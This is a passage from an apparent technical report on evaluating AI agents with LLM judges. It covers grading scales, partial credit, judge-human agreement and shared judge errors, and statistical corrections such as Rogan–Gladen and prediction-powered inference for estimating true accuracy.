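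This evidence only weakly supports using a scale of 0 to 5 to match answers with references. The lead over 0 to 100 is small, and each benchmark contributed only 25 items. The best scale also varied by task. The 0 to 10 scale did best on open-ended chat answers, while 0 to 100 did best on rating how similar two sentences are in meaning, the task closest to reference matching (0.928, compared with 0.905 for 0 to 5). Graders could use fractions on all three scales, so the experiment doesn't show whether six grades work better than eleven.

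Jo, Kim and Hee (*Change the Number, Change the Answer*, October 2026) had five models score 11,700 texts for political leaning, sentiment or toxicity on 16 different scales. They compared scales that differed in only one feature: the number of points, whether fractions were allowed, or whether negative numbers were included. Changing one feature shifted scores by about a tenth of the scale on average and moved about 20% of texts into a different third of it. For toxicity, 29 to 40% of texts moved to a different third, depending on the feature. Adding a detailed rubric made almost no difference, though more reasoning helped slightly.

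Developers can't convert a pass threshold from one scale to another by arithmetic. If 0.7 works well on a scale of 0 to 1, the right threshold on a scale of 0 to 10 may not be 7, so the developer has to check it against human grades again. Jo and colleagues also recommend a scale with no negative values for qualities that range from absent to strong. When 0 was the middle of the scale, models still seemed to treat it as "not toxic" and rated more texts as highly toxic. Correctness is a similar quality, so 0 should mean that nothing in the answer is right.

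### Partial credit or pass and fail

The main argument for partial credit is that pass-or-fail grading loses information. Suppose the reference names three firms, and the old version of an agent finds none of them while the new version finds two. The pass rate stays the same although the agent has improved. This matters most on hard tests, where few answers are completely right. Mankour and colleagues also consider it fairer to give some credit for part of the required information.

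The main argument for pass-or-fail grading is that a pass rate is easier to interpret than an average score, which doesn't distinguish a few wrong answers from many incomplete ones. An incomplete answer may also be useless to the user, for example if it names two firms when they need all three. Judges also have fewer difficult decisions to make when there is no middle grade.

Partial credit may not change which agent comes first. In Sharma and colleagues' test, it raised the scores of three research agents by 6 to 8 points (Google's rose from 61.5% to 67.7%), but their order stayed the same. This is limited evidence because the test had only three agents, and one was far behind the others.

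Promptfoo recommends pass or fail for deciding whether to release a version, and graded scores for following trends. Some judges in DSPy's *Metrics and evaluation* return a graded score when measuring a system, but a pass or fail when software is searching for a better prompt, because the search needs a clear signal.

Adding up partial credit can let an answer pass although it gets the most important thing wrong. Sharma and colleagues weight their criteria from −5 to 5 according to importance and treat those with a weight of 4 or 5, positive or negative, as mandatory. An answer's score is the weighted sum of the criteria it meets, divided by the sum of the positive weights. Suppose a question about a bankrupt firm has three criteria: the cause of the bankruptcy (weight 5), the year (3) and a source (2). An answer with the right year and a good source but the wrong cause scores

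$$\frac{5 \times 0 + 3 \times 1 + 2 \times 1}{5 + 3 + 2} = 0.5$$

This would be enough to pass at DeepEval's default threshold. If the developer required every mandatory criterion to pass, the answer would fail, and the developer could still give partial credit for the optional criteria.

Such a rule causes more false fails because the judge's errors on separate criteria add up, as in the earlier calculation with five criteria. The list of mandatory criteria should therefore be short.

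The same trade arises when several judges vote on one answer. Three judges that are each as accurate as the one in the running example, and whose errors are independent, would give these results:

| Rule | Correct answers that pass | Wrong answers that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One judge decides | 90% | 20% |
| Two of three must pass the answer | 97% | 10% |
| All three must pass the answer | 73% | 1% |

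Real judges tend to make the same mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller in practice. Promptfoo's example of a two-out-of-three vote uses a threshold of 0.66. A threshold of 0.67 would require all three judges to agree, because two thirds is slightly less than 0.67.

A judge can also return both a score and a verdict, as Anthropic's judge for its research agent did. Saving the scores lets the developer try another threshold later without paying for new grading. But the developer should fix the threshold for a comparison before seeing the results, because in a case like versions A and B, choosing it afterwards would decide which version wins.

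## How closely judges agree with human graders

In the running example, the judge agrees with people on 86 of 100 answers. If two people would also agree with each other on about 86, it is tempting to conclude that the judge can replace them. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The human labels are sound.
2. Overall agreement reflects both kinds of error, false passes and false fails.
3. The judge's errors are not systematic. They don't mostly push the pass rate in one direction or favour one kind of answer.
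4. Agreement on one set of answers carries over to new kinds of answer.

Any of these can be false while agreement looks high.

### Agreement on easy and hard material

Judges agree most closely with human graders on short answers. Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026), in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash grade answers to mathematics, factual and reading questions against reference answers. Two people then graded 400 of the answers without seeing Gemini's grades. They disagreed with each other on 10 answers, while Gemini disagreed with one of them on 5 and the other on 15.

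People agree less on longer quiz-style answers. In *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), three professional annotators and 54 judge models compared 1,994 answers with references, giving half marks for partial answers. Twenty-seven judges reached the top tier, which required an average kappa with the annotators no more than one standard deviation below the annotators' average kappa with each other. That standard deviation was calculated from only three numbers, one for each pair of annotators. Five of the 27 judges scored above the human average of 0.801, but one with 0.765 also qualified.

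In *Beyond Case Law*, GPT-4o compared answers about Korean fire-safety statutes with the official answers. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), agents look for flaws in real software design proposals for projects such as Linux and suggest revisions. Its judges use a rubric of yes-or-no criteria instead of a reference answer, based on the comments of the experts who reviewed each proposal. Two people graded 28 responses against these criteria, making 852 decisions each.

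The hardest material is German law. In *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini a reference solution and a ten-part rubric for each exam case. Each of 45 solutions also received three blind human reviews.

| Material | What the judge received | Kappa between people | Kappa between judge and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | Reference | 0.95 | 0.93 and 0.97 |
| Quiz-style answers | Reference | 0.80 | Up to 0.81 |
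| Statute questions | Reference | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Software design | Rubric only | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| German law exams | Reference and rubric | Not reported | 0.60 |

The 0.74 for statute questions is calculated from the published shares of each kind of error. The 0.60 for German law comes from comparing the judge's pass or fail with the reviewers' average grade. The judges of software design and statute questions are very similar in the errors they make, although by the argument above only the software design judge could replace a person.

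### When people disagree or share a mistake

When human graders often disagree, a judge can easily agree with them as often as they agree with each other. Suppose two graders each mark 80% of answers correctly as right or wrong, and their errors are independent. They would agree on 68% of answers. A judge with the same accuracy, whose errors are also independent, would agree with each of them on 68% too, so it would match the human agreement rate while misgrading one answer in five.

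Human graders disagree widely on answers in German law. Nagl and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which 23 graders marked the same 15 exams on a scale of 0 to 18. The highest and lowest grades for an answer differed by 6.5 points on average, and a pass requires 4. In their own study, the three blind reviews of a solution differed by an average of 24 points out of 100. The judge's scores differed from the reviewers' mean by an average of 11 points.

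The mean of several people's grades is easier to match than one person's grade, because individual quirks partly cancel. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026), five judges had an average correlation on one criterion of 0.42 with a single human rater and 0.52 with the mean of three raters. The raters' correlation with each other was 0.47, so the judges look worse than people in the first comparison and better in the second. A fair test measures how well the judge and a person each match the same grades.

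People can also agree because they share a mistake. In the studies of short answers and statutes, the human graders used the same references as the judge, so an incorrect reference could have misled them all.

Some studies have only one human grader. In *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale*, Shetty, Upadhayaya and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 grade 989 essay answers from a mock exam for financial analysts, using a reference answer and a rubric. A certified human grader gave the same score on about 70% of questions but awarded 5.6 points more on average. Without a second human grader, we can't tell whether GPT-4.1 graded too strictly or the human graded too generously.

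### High agreement with many false fails

*SLR-Eval* combines nine verdicts on each criterion, three from each of three models, and gives credit if at least five are positive. The two human reviewers agreed with each other on 763 criteria, and the panel of models matched them on 95.8% of these. In all 32 mismatches, the panel withheld credit that both reviewers had given.

The reviewers' published marking rates imply that about 211 of the 763 criteria were met. The panel therefore rejected 15% of the met criteria and accepted none of the unmet ones. The overall agreement figure obscures these errors because most criteria were unmet, so a grader that rejected every criterion would have matched the reviewers 72% of the time.

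The statute judge's results are similar. In *Beyond Case Law*, false fails made up 10.8% of all answers and false passes 0.9%. Human graders marked 72% of the answers correct, so the judge failed 15% of the correct answers and passed 3% of the wrong ones.

Both graders have a sensitivity of about 0.85 and a specificity close to 1. Yet one agrees with people 96% of the time and the other, in the statute test, 88%, largely because correct answers were much more common in that test.

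*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports Google's warning that a lenient judge can appear accurate when most answers are valid, even though it misses errors.

### Errors in one direction

False passes and false fails nearly cancel in the running example, but not in these two studies. The statute judge passed 62% of the answers, while people passed 72%. The software panel marked 22% of criteria as met, while the two reviewers marked 28% and 32%.

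The instructions may explain some of this strictness. The statute judge had to reply with a single digit and no explanation, so it couldn't work through whether a longer answer agreed with a short reference. The few wrong answers it passed included general ones that left out a necessary name, such as the responsible ministry. The software judges' prompt gives no credit for partial coverage and forbids inferring anything the agent didn't state, rules that people may apply less literally.

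The direction of the error varies between judges, so a developer has to measure it for each judge and task. The judge of JAMN Bot's answers gave higher grades for correctness than people did, while the German law judge's average grade was within 0.01 points of the reviewers' average.

A judge that is equally strict with every agent can still rank them reasonably well. In *SLR-Eval*, two human reviewers graded two agents on each of 14 tasks. The panel ranked the agents in the same order as one reviewer on 12 tasks and the same order as the other on 11.

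### Consistency and correctness

A judge that always prefers the first of two answers gives the same verdict every time, but the verdict has nothing to do with quality. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found a milder form of this problem in real judges, whose verdicts were often very stable between runs, which masked a severe bias towards one position. According to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), researchers have extensively tested whether judges repeat their verdicts, but have paid much less attention to whether the verdicts measure what they are supposed to.

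Agreement between different judges is also a form of consistency. Mukherjee and colleagues compared five judge models with three human raters on 1,182 answers to everyday, health and finance questions in eight Indian languages. The judges had a rubric but no reference answers. The table gives average correlations:

| Criterion | Judges with each other | People with each other | Judges with people |
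|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable language | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Invented content | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Meeting the task's requirements | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

On the first two criteria, the judges agreed with each other about as much as people agreed with each other, but they agreed much less with people. They apparently shared a standard that differed from the human one. The gap was smaller on the criterion for the task's requirements, which a grader can check. This is encouraging for reference matching, which is also checkable, but the result covers only one criterion.

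Judges can become more consistent without becoming more correct, as Han and Kim found when they rewrote rubric clauses. Editing the clauses that divided the judges raised agreement among them on news summaries by 0.069 on a scale similar to kappa, while editing the same number of other clauses hardly affected it. The edits led the judges to interpret the disputed clauses the same way, but that interpretation was no closer to the experts'.

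### Why a panel keeps shared errors

A majority vote removes many independent errors, as the earlier example of three judges showed, but it can't remove an error that most of the judges share.

Suppose that a share $s$ of wrong answers misleads every judge, perhaps because all of them learned the same false fact. On the remaining wrong answers, the judges err independently, and a majority is wrong with probability $m$. The share of wrong answers that the panel passes is then

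$$s + (1-s)\,m$$

Adding judges shrinks $m$ towards zero but leaves $s$ unchanged. The judge in the running example passes 20% of wrong answers. If half of those errors are shared, $s$ is 10%, and larger panels help much less:

| Number of judges | Wrong answers passed if all errors are independent | Wrong answers passed if half are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10% | 13% |
| 9 | 2% | 10% |

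Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, call this problem "correlation collapse". They studied panels of judges that chose between two answers without a reference. The majority vote of 17 judges was wrong on 23% of items from MMLU, a set of exam questions. On items from Chatbot Arena, it differed from the human preference 34% of the time, though people often disagree with each other about those too. They also used the judges' behaviour to rank the panel's decisions by risk, and the majority was still wrong on 6% of the lowest-risk half of the MMLU items.

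In *SLR-Eval*, using the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single verdict raised agreement with each reviewer by only about one percentage point. Most of the remaining errors were false fails.

Using a panel helps more when individual judges are noisy. For invented content, Mukherjee and colleagues' results imply that one judge's scores have a correlation of about 0.29 with the mean of two people's scores, compared with 0.41 for a panel of five. They extrapolate that an unlimited number of similar judges would reach about 0.43, just below the 0.44 for a third person. This comparison favours the panel, since several people would also do better than one.

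According to Lagonsin, Google suggests using agreement between models to detect when grading gets worse, without needing immediate human review. Disagreement is a good reason to check an answer. But judges that share an error will still agree, so people should also check some answers on which the judges are unanimous.

### Length, style and related models

Google's guidance lists several biases that matter even when a judge grades one answer at a time. Judges may reward long, confident answers, give too much weight to grammar and formatting, or favour answers from their own model family. A reference limits these biases on short factual questions, where a wrong date is a mismatch however well the answer is written, but it limits them less on long answers.

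In recent tests where the judge had reference answers, it showed little bias towards related models. In Chauhan and colleagues' sample, Gemini 2.5 Flash graded answers that came half from itself and half from GPT-4o. Its kappa with human graders was 0.95 for both halves. That amounts to about 5 disagreements per 200 answers, too few to rule out a small bias. In *Beyond Case Law*, GPT-4o graded its own answers more strictly than people did.

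Nagl and colleagues regraded 12 AI systems' solutions with five more judges, from several companies. The resulting rankings correlated with the original at 0.92 to 0.97, so no judge moved its own model family far up the list. This check would miss a preference that all the judges share, such as one for prose that sounds like a language model, but human grades provide some evidence on that. The original judge gave solutions that people had written with AI help 15.7 points more than unaided ones. Blind human reviewers, who graded a smaller sample, found a gap of about 14 points. A preference for AI prose could therefore explain only a small part of the gap in the judge's grades.

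On the 45 solutions, Nagl and colleagues found that the judge gave less credit than human graders did to solutions that shared many words with the reference. This is the opposite of what would be expected if the judge rewarded answers for copying the reference's wording.

Length is harder to separate from quality, because a longer answer may be better. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, faced this problem when they used GPT-4o to judge answers to quiz-style questions. Models trained to sound warm made 7.4 percentage points more errors than the originals, but also wrote shorter answers, averaging 734 characters instead of 877. Each additional 100 characters was associated with 0.32 points fewer errors. Controlling for length reduced the difference between the models only to 7.0 points, so the judge's preference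 for longer answers could not explain the result, even if it was entirely a bias. A developer can run the same analysis when a new version of an agent writes longer answers.

A more direct check is to add a few true but irrelevant sentences to some answers, or rewrite them in a different style, and grade them again. These edits don't change whether the answers are correct, so if verdicts change more often than when the judge regrades identical text, length or style is affecting the verdicts.

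### Replacement tests and new kinds of answer

A replacement test directly checks whether a judge could take a human grader's place. Nagl and colleagues used the version that Calderon, Reichart and Dror proposed. It sets aside one human grader at a time and compares how closely that person and the judge match the remaining graders. Because the judge is cheaper than a person, it can do slightly worse and still win the comparison. The judge passes if it wins, by a statistical test, against at least half of the graders.

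On human-written solutions, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 each beat three of the five reviewers. The other four judges failed the test. A variant of the test used the grade from the person who had written the exam case as the target. GPT-5.4-mini again beat three of the five reviewers on human-written solutions, but none on model-written ones. All six judges did worse on the model-written solutions, although they had the reference in both cases.

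Both results are based on little data. Each reviewer had graded between 7 and 21 of the solutions, while the test's designers recommend 50 to 100. The 95% confidence interval for the winning share of 60% runs from 15% to 95%. Only 15 of the solutions were model-written, and a judge can fail such a test just because there are too few comparisons to show that it is good enough. But the judge's correlation with the reviewers' average grade was also lower on model-written solutions, at 0.64 compared with 0.76. Agents' answers are model-written, so a developer shouldn't rely on a judge that people have checked only on human writing.

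A judge that does well on one task may not do well on another either. In *Reliability without Validity*, judges' ranks changed by as many as 14 places between benchmarks. A single validation sample can also mix tasks. Ibrahim and colleagues had people label 470 outputs, but half came from a test of whether models refuse harmful requests. One agreement figure for all 470 would be weak evidence of how well the judge graded quiz answers.

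### Drawing and renewing a calibration set

A calibration set should come from the batch the developer wants to measure and include answers from every version in the comparison. The simplest method is a random sample, but it contains few wrong answers if the agent is good. At a true accuracy of 90%, a sample of 100 has about 10 wrong answers, which is too few to estimate specificity.

The developer can instead take equal numbers of answers that the judge passed and failed, much as Chauhan and colleagues balanced their sample. In the running example, the judge passes 62% of answers, so a sample of 50 passes and 50 fails contains too many fails. Without weighting, the developer would estimate sensitivity at about 0.85 and specificity at about 0.87, when the real values are 0.90 and 0.80. Giving the passed answers 62% of the total weight and the failed ones 38% corrects both estimates.

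Even a sample of 100 answers, 60 correct and 40 wrong, leaves wide 95% intervals of about 0.80 to 0.95 for sensitivity and 0.65 to 0.90 for specificity. If each answer is graded on several criteria, the verdicts on the same answer are correlated, so 852 decisions about 28 answers provide much less information than decisions about 852 separate answers. *SLR-Eval* accounts for this by resampling whole answers when it calculates its intervals.

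As with graded examples, two people should grade the answers separately, then settle their disagreements and correct any faulty references they find. They shouldn't see the judge's verdict or know which version of the agent wrote an answer. Their original grades show how often people agree with each other.

A developer who changes the judge's model, prompt or pass threshold does not need new human labels, and only has to run the new judge on the same answers and compare its grades with the existing labels. Mukherjee and colleagues warn that companies can alter the models they host without notice, so the developer should repeat this check regularly even without a planned change.

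A new version of the agent requires new human labels, especially if it uses a different model or writes in a different style. Labeling 50 new answers is enough to reveal a large shift in the judge's error rate. If about 30 are correct and the judge still fails 10% of correct answers, it should wrongly fail about 3. At that rate, it would wrongly fail 8 or more less than 1% of the time, so a count that high is a good reason to label a full new set.

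## Estimating true accuracy from the judge's verdicts

A calibration set shows roughly how often the judge makes each kind of error. The developer can use those rates to estimate the true accuracy from the pass rate.

### How the judge's errors shift the pass rate

A judge passes an answer in two situations: the answer is correct and the judge recognises it, or the answer is wrong and the judge misses the mistake. Write $\theta$ for the true accuracy, $p$ for the pass rate, and Se and Sp for sensitivity and specificity. Then, on average,

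$$p = \theta \cdot \text{Se} + (1-\theta)(1-\text{Sp})$$

The judge in the running example has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80, so $p = 0.20 + 0.70\,\theta$. It would give these pass rates to agents of different strength:

| True accuracy | Expected pass rate | Error in points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | +17 |
| 30% | 41% | +11 |
| 60% | 62% | +2 |
| 67% | 67% | 0 |
| 90% | 83% | −7 |
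| 100% | 90% | −10 |

The judge inflates weak agents and deflates strong ones. A weak agent gives many wrong answers, so the judge has many chances to pass one by mistake and few chances to fail a correct one. For a strong agent it is the other way round. The errors cancel when false passes and false fails are equally common, which happens at a true accuracy of

$$\theta^* = \frac{1-\text{Sp}}{(1-\text{Sp}) + (1-\text{Se})} = \frac{0.20}{0.20 + 0.10} \approx 67\%$$

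In the running example, the judge's estimate is only two points too high because the agent's true accuracy happens to be near this value. A strict judge has a much lower crossover. The judge of Korean statutes described earlier failed 15% of correct answers and passed 3% of wrong ones, so its errors cancel when an agent's true accuracy is about 17%. It understates the accuracy of any agent above that level, which includes nearly every agent worth testing.

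### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Solving the equation for $\theta$ gives

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + \text{Sp} - 1}{\text{Se} + \text{Sp} - 1} = \frac{p + \text{Sp} - 1}{J}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for model judges. If the judge passes 62% of the 400 answers, the estimate is

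$$\hat\theta = \frac{0.62 + 0.80 - 1}{0.70} = 0.60$$

The formula can give impossible results. This judge should pass between 20% and 90% of a large batch, and a pass rate of 95% would imply an accuracy of 107%. Lee and colleagues' code cuts such values off at 0 or 100%. An accuracy slightly outside those limits may be due to chance, but one far outside them suggests that the judge makes different errors on the batch than it made on the calibration set.

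The same idea works for scales with more than two grades. The developer measures how often answers that deserve each grade receive every other grade, then solves the resulting equations together. Lee and colleagues simulated 1,000 conference papers on a six-grade scale, with a judge that avoided the highest and lowest grades. The judge put about 312 papers in the "weak accept" grade, where 250 belonged, and the correction reduced this to about 265. Every extra grade adds error rates to estimate, so rare grades need more human labels or have to be merged with others.

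### How uncertain the corrected figure is

The correction removes the bias but adds noise, because the developer has only estimates of sensitivity and specificity. Let $n$ be the number of answers the judge graded, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ the numbers of correct and wrong answers in the calibration set. The variance that Lee and colleagues give is approximately

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{\text{Sp}(1-\text{Sp})}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{\text{Se}(1-\text{Se})}{m_1}\right]$$

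The first term in the brackets is the chance variation in the pass rate. The second and third come from estimating specificity and sensitivity. With 400 graded answers, 40 wrong calibration answers and 60 correct ones, the terms are 0.00059, 0.00064 and 0.00054. Their sum divided by $J^2$ is 0.0036, so the standard error is 0.060 and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about ±12 points. The uncorrected pass rate has a margin of about ±5 points, but that margin is centered on the wrong number and ignores the judge's errors.

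The formula treats the calibration answers as separate from the 400 answers. In the running example, they come from the same batch, so all the margins here are approximate.

For small calibration sets, Lee and colleagues adjust the interval by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts behind each error rate, and they adjust the pass rate similarly. In the running example, the adjusted interval runs from about 47% to 72%. In their simulations with 1,000 graded answers and 200 calibration answers, the adjusted intervals contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw pass rate almost never contained it, except near the crossover.

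Dividing by $J$ magnifies every source of noise. If $J$ is 0.7, a one-point fluctuation in the pass rate changes the corrected estimate by 1.4 points, and if $J$ is 0.3, by more than three. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) therefore recommends reporting $J$ alongside any corrected estimate and treating the estimate with more caution when $J$ is low.

The correction can add more error through noise than it removes by reducing bias. Lee and colleagues ranked six chat models by how often people preferred their replies, using human votes on 10% of the comparisons for calibration. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the raw win rates never gave the correct ranking in 100 random splits of the data, while the corrected ones gave it in 37. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the raw win rates gave the correct ranking in 86 splits and the corrected ones in only 46. The correction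 improved GPT-4.1's results only when the calibration share rose to 40%.

### Human labels alone

The 100 calibration answers are a random sample, and people called 60 of them correct. That is already an unbiased estimate of the agent's accuracy, with a margin of

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{100}} \approx \pm 10 \text{ points}$$

This is narrower than the ±12 that the developer gets by adding 400 verdicts and the Rogan–Gladen correction. (If the developer cares only about these 400 answers and not about similar questions in general, the margin from human labels alone shrinks to about ±8, since a quarter of the answers are then known exactly.)

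Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected estimate is better than one from human labels alone, assuming an unlimited supply of judge-graded answers. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.854. When both are 0.90, the judge helps if the true accuracy is between 17% and 83%, and when both are 0.95, it helps between 6% and 94%. Near 0 or 100%, human labels already have little variance, so a judge can reduce the error less.

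The judge in the running example lies exactly on the boundary of the same condition. Even with unlimited verdicts, the Rogan–Gladen estimate would be only as good as human labels alone at a true accuracy of 57%, and worse at any other accuracy.

Lee and colleagues tested seven real judges on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' replies. None reached the favourable region, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, another set of comparisons, GPT-4.1 mini did reach it. Both tests are about which reply people prefer, and neither uses a reference answer. Judges that compare short answers with a reference can have much higher sensitivity and specificity, so they are more likely to be worth adding.

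### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan–Gladen estimate does worse than human labels alone because it uses the calibration set only to estimate the judge's error rates. It doesn't use the fact that 60 of the set's 100 randomly drawn answers were correct. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts with that 60% and uses the judge's verdicts to improve the estimate.

Suppose that the judge passes 65% of the full batch, although it passed only 62% of the calibration set. The method then has four steps:

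1. Take the human result on the calibration set, 60%.
2. Compare the judge's pass rates on the batch and on the calibration set. The batch is 3 points higher.
3. Treat the gap as a sign that the random sample contained slightly too few correct answers.
4. Raise the human result by some share $\lambda$ of the gap.

As a formula,

$$\hat\theta = \bar y + \lambda\,(p_{\text{batch}} - p_{\text{cal}})$$

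where $\bar y$ is the share of calibration answers that people called correct. Plain PPI sets $\lambda$ to 1, which gives 63%. This is the same as taking the batch's pass rate of 65% and subtracting the 2 points by which the judge was too generous on the calibration set. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 ignores the judge.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, choose the $\lambda$ that minimises the variance. For pass-or-fail verdicts, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, show that it has a simple form:

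$$\lambda^* = \frac{n}{n+m}\,\big[\Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{pass}) - \Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{fail})\big]$$

Here $m$ is the size of the calibration set. In the running example, 54 of the 62 answers the judge passed were correct (87%), and so were 6 of the 38 it failed (16%). The difference between these rates is 0.71, and multiplying it by 400/500 gives a $\lambda$ of 0.57. The estimate therefore rises by 1.7 points to 61.7%. If the judge were uninformative, the difference would be near zero and PPI++ would give its verdicts almost no weight. The Rogan–Gladen formula would give 64.3%, because it magnifies the gap.

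Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *No Free Lunch* that survey statisticians have long used both versions, under the names "difference estimator" and "generalized regression estimator", to combine a small survey with data on the whole population.

### How many human labels to collect

With the running example's judge, 400 graded answers and a random calibration set, the formulas give these 95% margins in points:

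| Human labels | Human labels alone | Rogan–Gladen | Plain PPI | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±13.6 | ±15.2 | ±11.4 | ±10.1 |
| 100 | ±9.6 | ±11.8 | ±8.7 | ±7.4 |
| 200 | ±6.8 | ±9.6 | ±7.0 | ±5.5 |

More human labels cannot bring the Rogan–Gladen margin below ±6.8, because the chance variation in the 400 verdicts remains and the formula divides it by $J$. With 200 labels, plain PPI gives a wider margin than human labels alone, because the verdicts add more noise than information.

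To plan a calibration set, the developer can use the way *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) splits the variance of plain PPI:

$$\text{Var} = \frac{\text{variance of the verdicts}}{n} + \frac{\text{variance of (human label} - \text{verdict)}}{m}$$

In the running example, the two variances are 0.236 and 0.140. For a margin of ±8 points, the total variance of the estimate must be at most 0.00167. The 400 verdicts contribute 0.00059, which leaves 0.00108 for the human labels, so the developer needs at least 0.140/0.00108, or about 130 labels. The developer can estimate the two variances from a pilot sample.

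*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of removing the bias can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. The largest possible saving depends on the correlation $\rho$ between verdicts and human labels. With unlimited verdicts, each human label is worth $1/(1-\rho^2)$ labels used without the judge. The running example's judge has a $\rho^2$ of 0.50, so each label is worth two. If the agent improved to 90% accuracy and the judge's error rates stayed the same, each would be worth only about 1.5. In the paper's experiments, savings of more than half were rare and occurred only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

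When the calibration set is very small, PPI++ can do worse than human labels alone, because the estimate of $\lambda$ is unreliable. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe PPI++ as never worse, but their proof applies to large samples. Mani and colleagues calculated that for normally distributed data and $m$ labels, PPI++ helps only if the correlation exceeds $1/\sqrt{m-2}$. This threshold is about 0.24 with 20 labels and 0.10 with 100, well below the running example's 0.71.

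If the developer uses the same labels to choose $\lambda$ and to calculate the margin, the margin always comes out narrower than the one from human labels alone, even when the estimate is worse. In a test on protein data with 20 labels, intervals calculated this way contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than ordinary intervals. To avoid this, the developer can choose $\lambda$ on one half of the labels, apply it to the other half, then swap the halves and average the two results.

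### Which method to use

Chen and colleagues proved that in large samples even plain PPI has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen for any imperfect judge that is better than chance. They also compared the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, using a random 10% of each dataset for calibration. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen, which made the latter almost uninformative. The judges in this test were poor, with a $J$ between 0.14 and 0.46. The ordinary formula gives intervals of about 24 to 26 points from the 41 to 49 human labels alone, so using these judges did not narrow the intervals, even with PPI++.

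Lee and colleagues accept that PPI can have lower variance, but prefer Rogan–Gladen because it stays unbiased when the share of correct answers differs between the calibration set and the batch. In their simulation, the agent's accuracy was 50% and the share of correct calibration answers ranged from 25% to 75%. Rogan–Gladen was unbiased throughout. By the bias formula, plain PPI would be off by up to 10 points at either end of that range. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), which proposes a rival method, confirms Rogan–Gladen's advantage. Under similar shifts, Rogan–Gladen's average bias stayed below 0.7 points, while the rival method was off by as much as 14.

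The claim assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on the calibration answers as on the batch. Lee and colleagues justify this by noting that evaluators use the same judge and prompt for both. This justification is weak because some answers can still be harder for the same judge to grade than others, which they list as a limitation.

Two changes to the running example show what each method can and cannot handle. In the first, the developer deliberately picks 50 correct and 50 wrong answers for calibration. In the second, the share of correct answers is right, but the wrong answers in the calibration set are more obvious than those in the batch, so that specificity is 0.80 in the calibration set and only 0.65 in the batch. The true accuracy is 60% throughout, and $\lambda$ stays at 0.57:

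| Calibration set | Rogan–Gladen | Plain PPI | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of the batch | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Equal numbers of correct and wrong answers | 60% | 57% | 54% |
| Wrong answers too easy to recognise | 69% | 66% | 63% |

Rogan–Gladen is the only method that stays accurate under the first change, but it has the largest error under the second because it divides the unexpected rise in the pass rate by $J$, which enlarges it.

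The dispute is therefore largely about how developers collect their labels. Lee and colleagues consider a calibration set that someone labelled in advance and reuses for new batches. If the developer instead draws the calibration answers at random from the batch, as in this report's running example, both methods are valid and PPI++ is the better choice. Chen and colleagues' proofs assume such a random draw and leave other cases to future work.

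Rogan–Gladen also lets the developer choose the mix of wrong and correct calibration answers. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about 10 of each first, then collecting more of whichever kind contributes more uncertainty. For the running example, their rule gives 46 wrong and 54 correct answers, which would narrow the margin by only about a tenth of a point compared with the 40 wrong and 60 correct in the random sample. Reaching the chosen mix also takes extra grading, since nobody knows which answers are wrong until people have graded them.

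When a random draw isn't possible, Rogan–Gladen is the natural fallback, provided the judge's measured error rates also apply to the answers being graded. They may not if the agent has changed. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, found that reusing the judge's error rates from an old version of the agent raised the error in comparisons of coding agents from 3.8 to 19.5 points. If the error rates depend on something visible, such as answer length, Lee and colleagues suggest measuring them separately for short and long answers, correcting each group and then combining the results. Each group then needs its own human labels.

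## Grading agents that work in many steps

Even a perfect estimate of true accuracy covers only the agent's final answers. An agent that works in many steps also produces a transcript, and an agent that can act leaves behind an end state, such as a new entry in an airline's database. Developers can grade all three, but a human reference answer is enough to grade only the final answer.

A correct reference answer of "1931" shows that a final answer of "1932" is wrong, but it doesn't show whether the research behind that answer was any good. A person could also write a reference list of steps, but the list would describe only one of many possible routes. To grade the end state an agent produces, the developer needs a reference state instead of a sentence. For example, the reference state could be one reservation for a named passenger on a particular flight, which code can compare with the database.

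### Four cases

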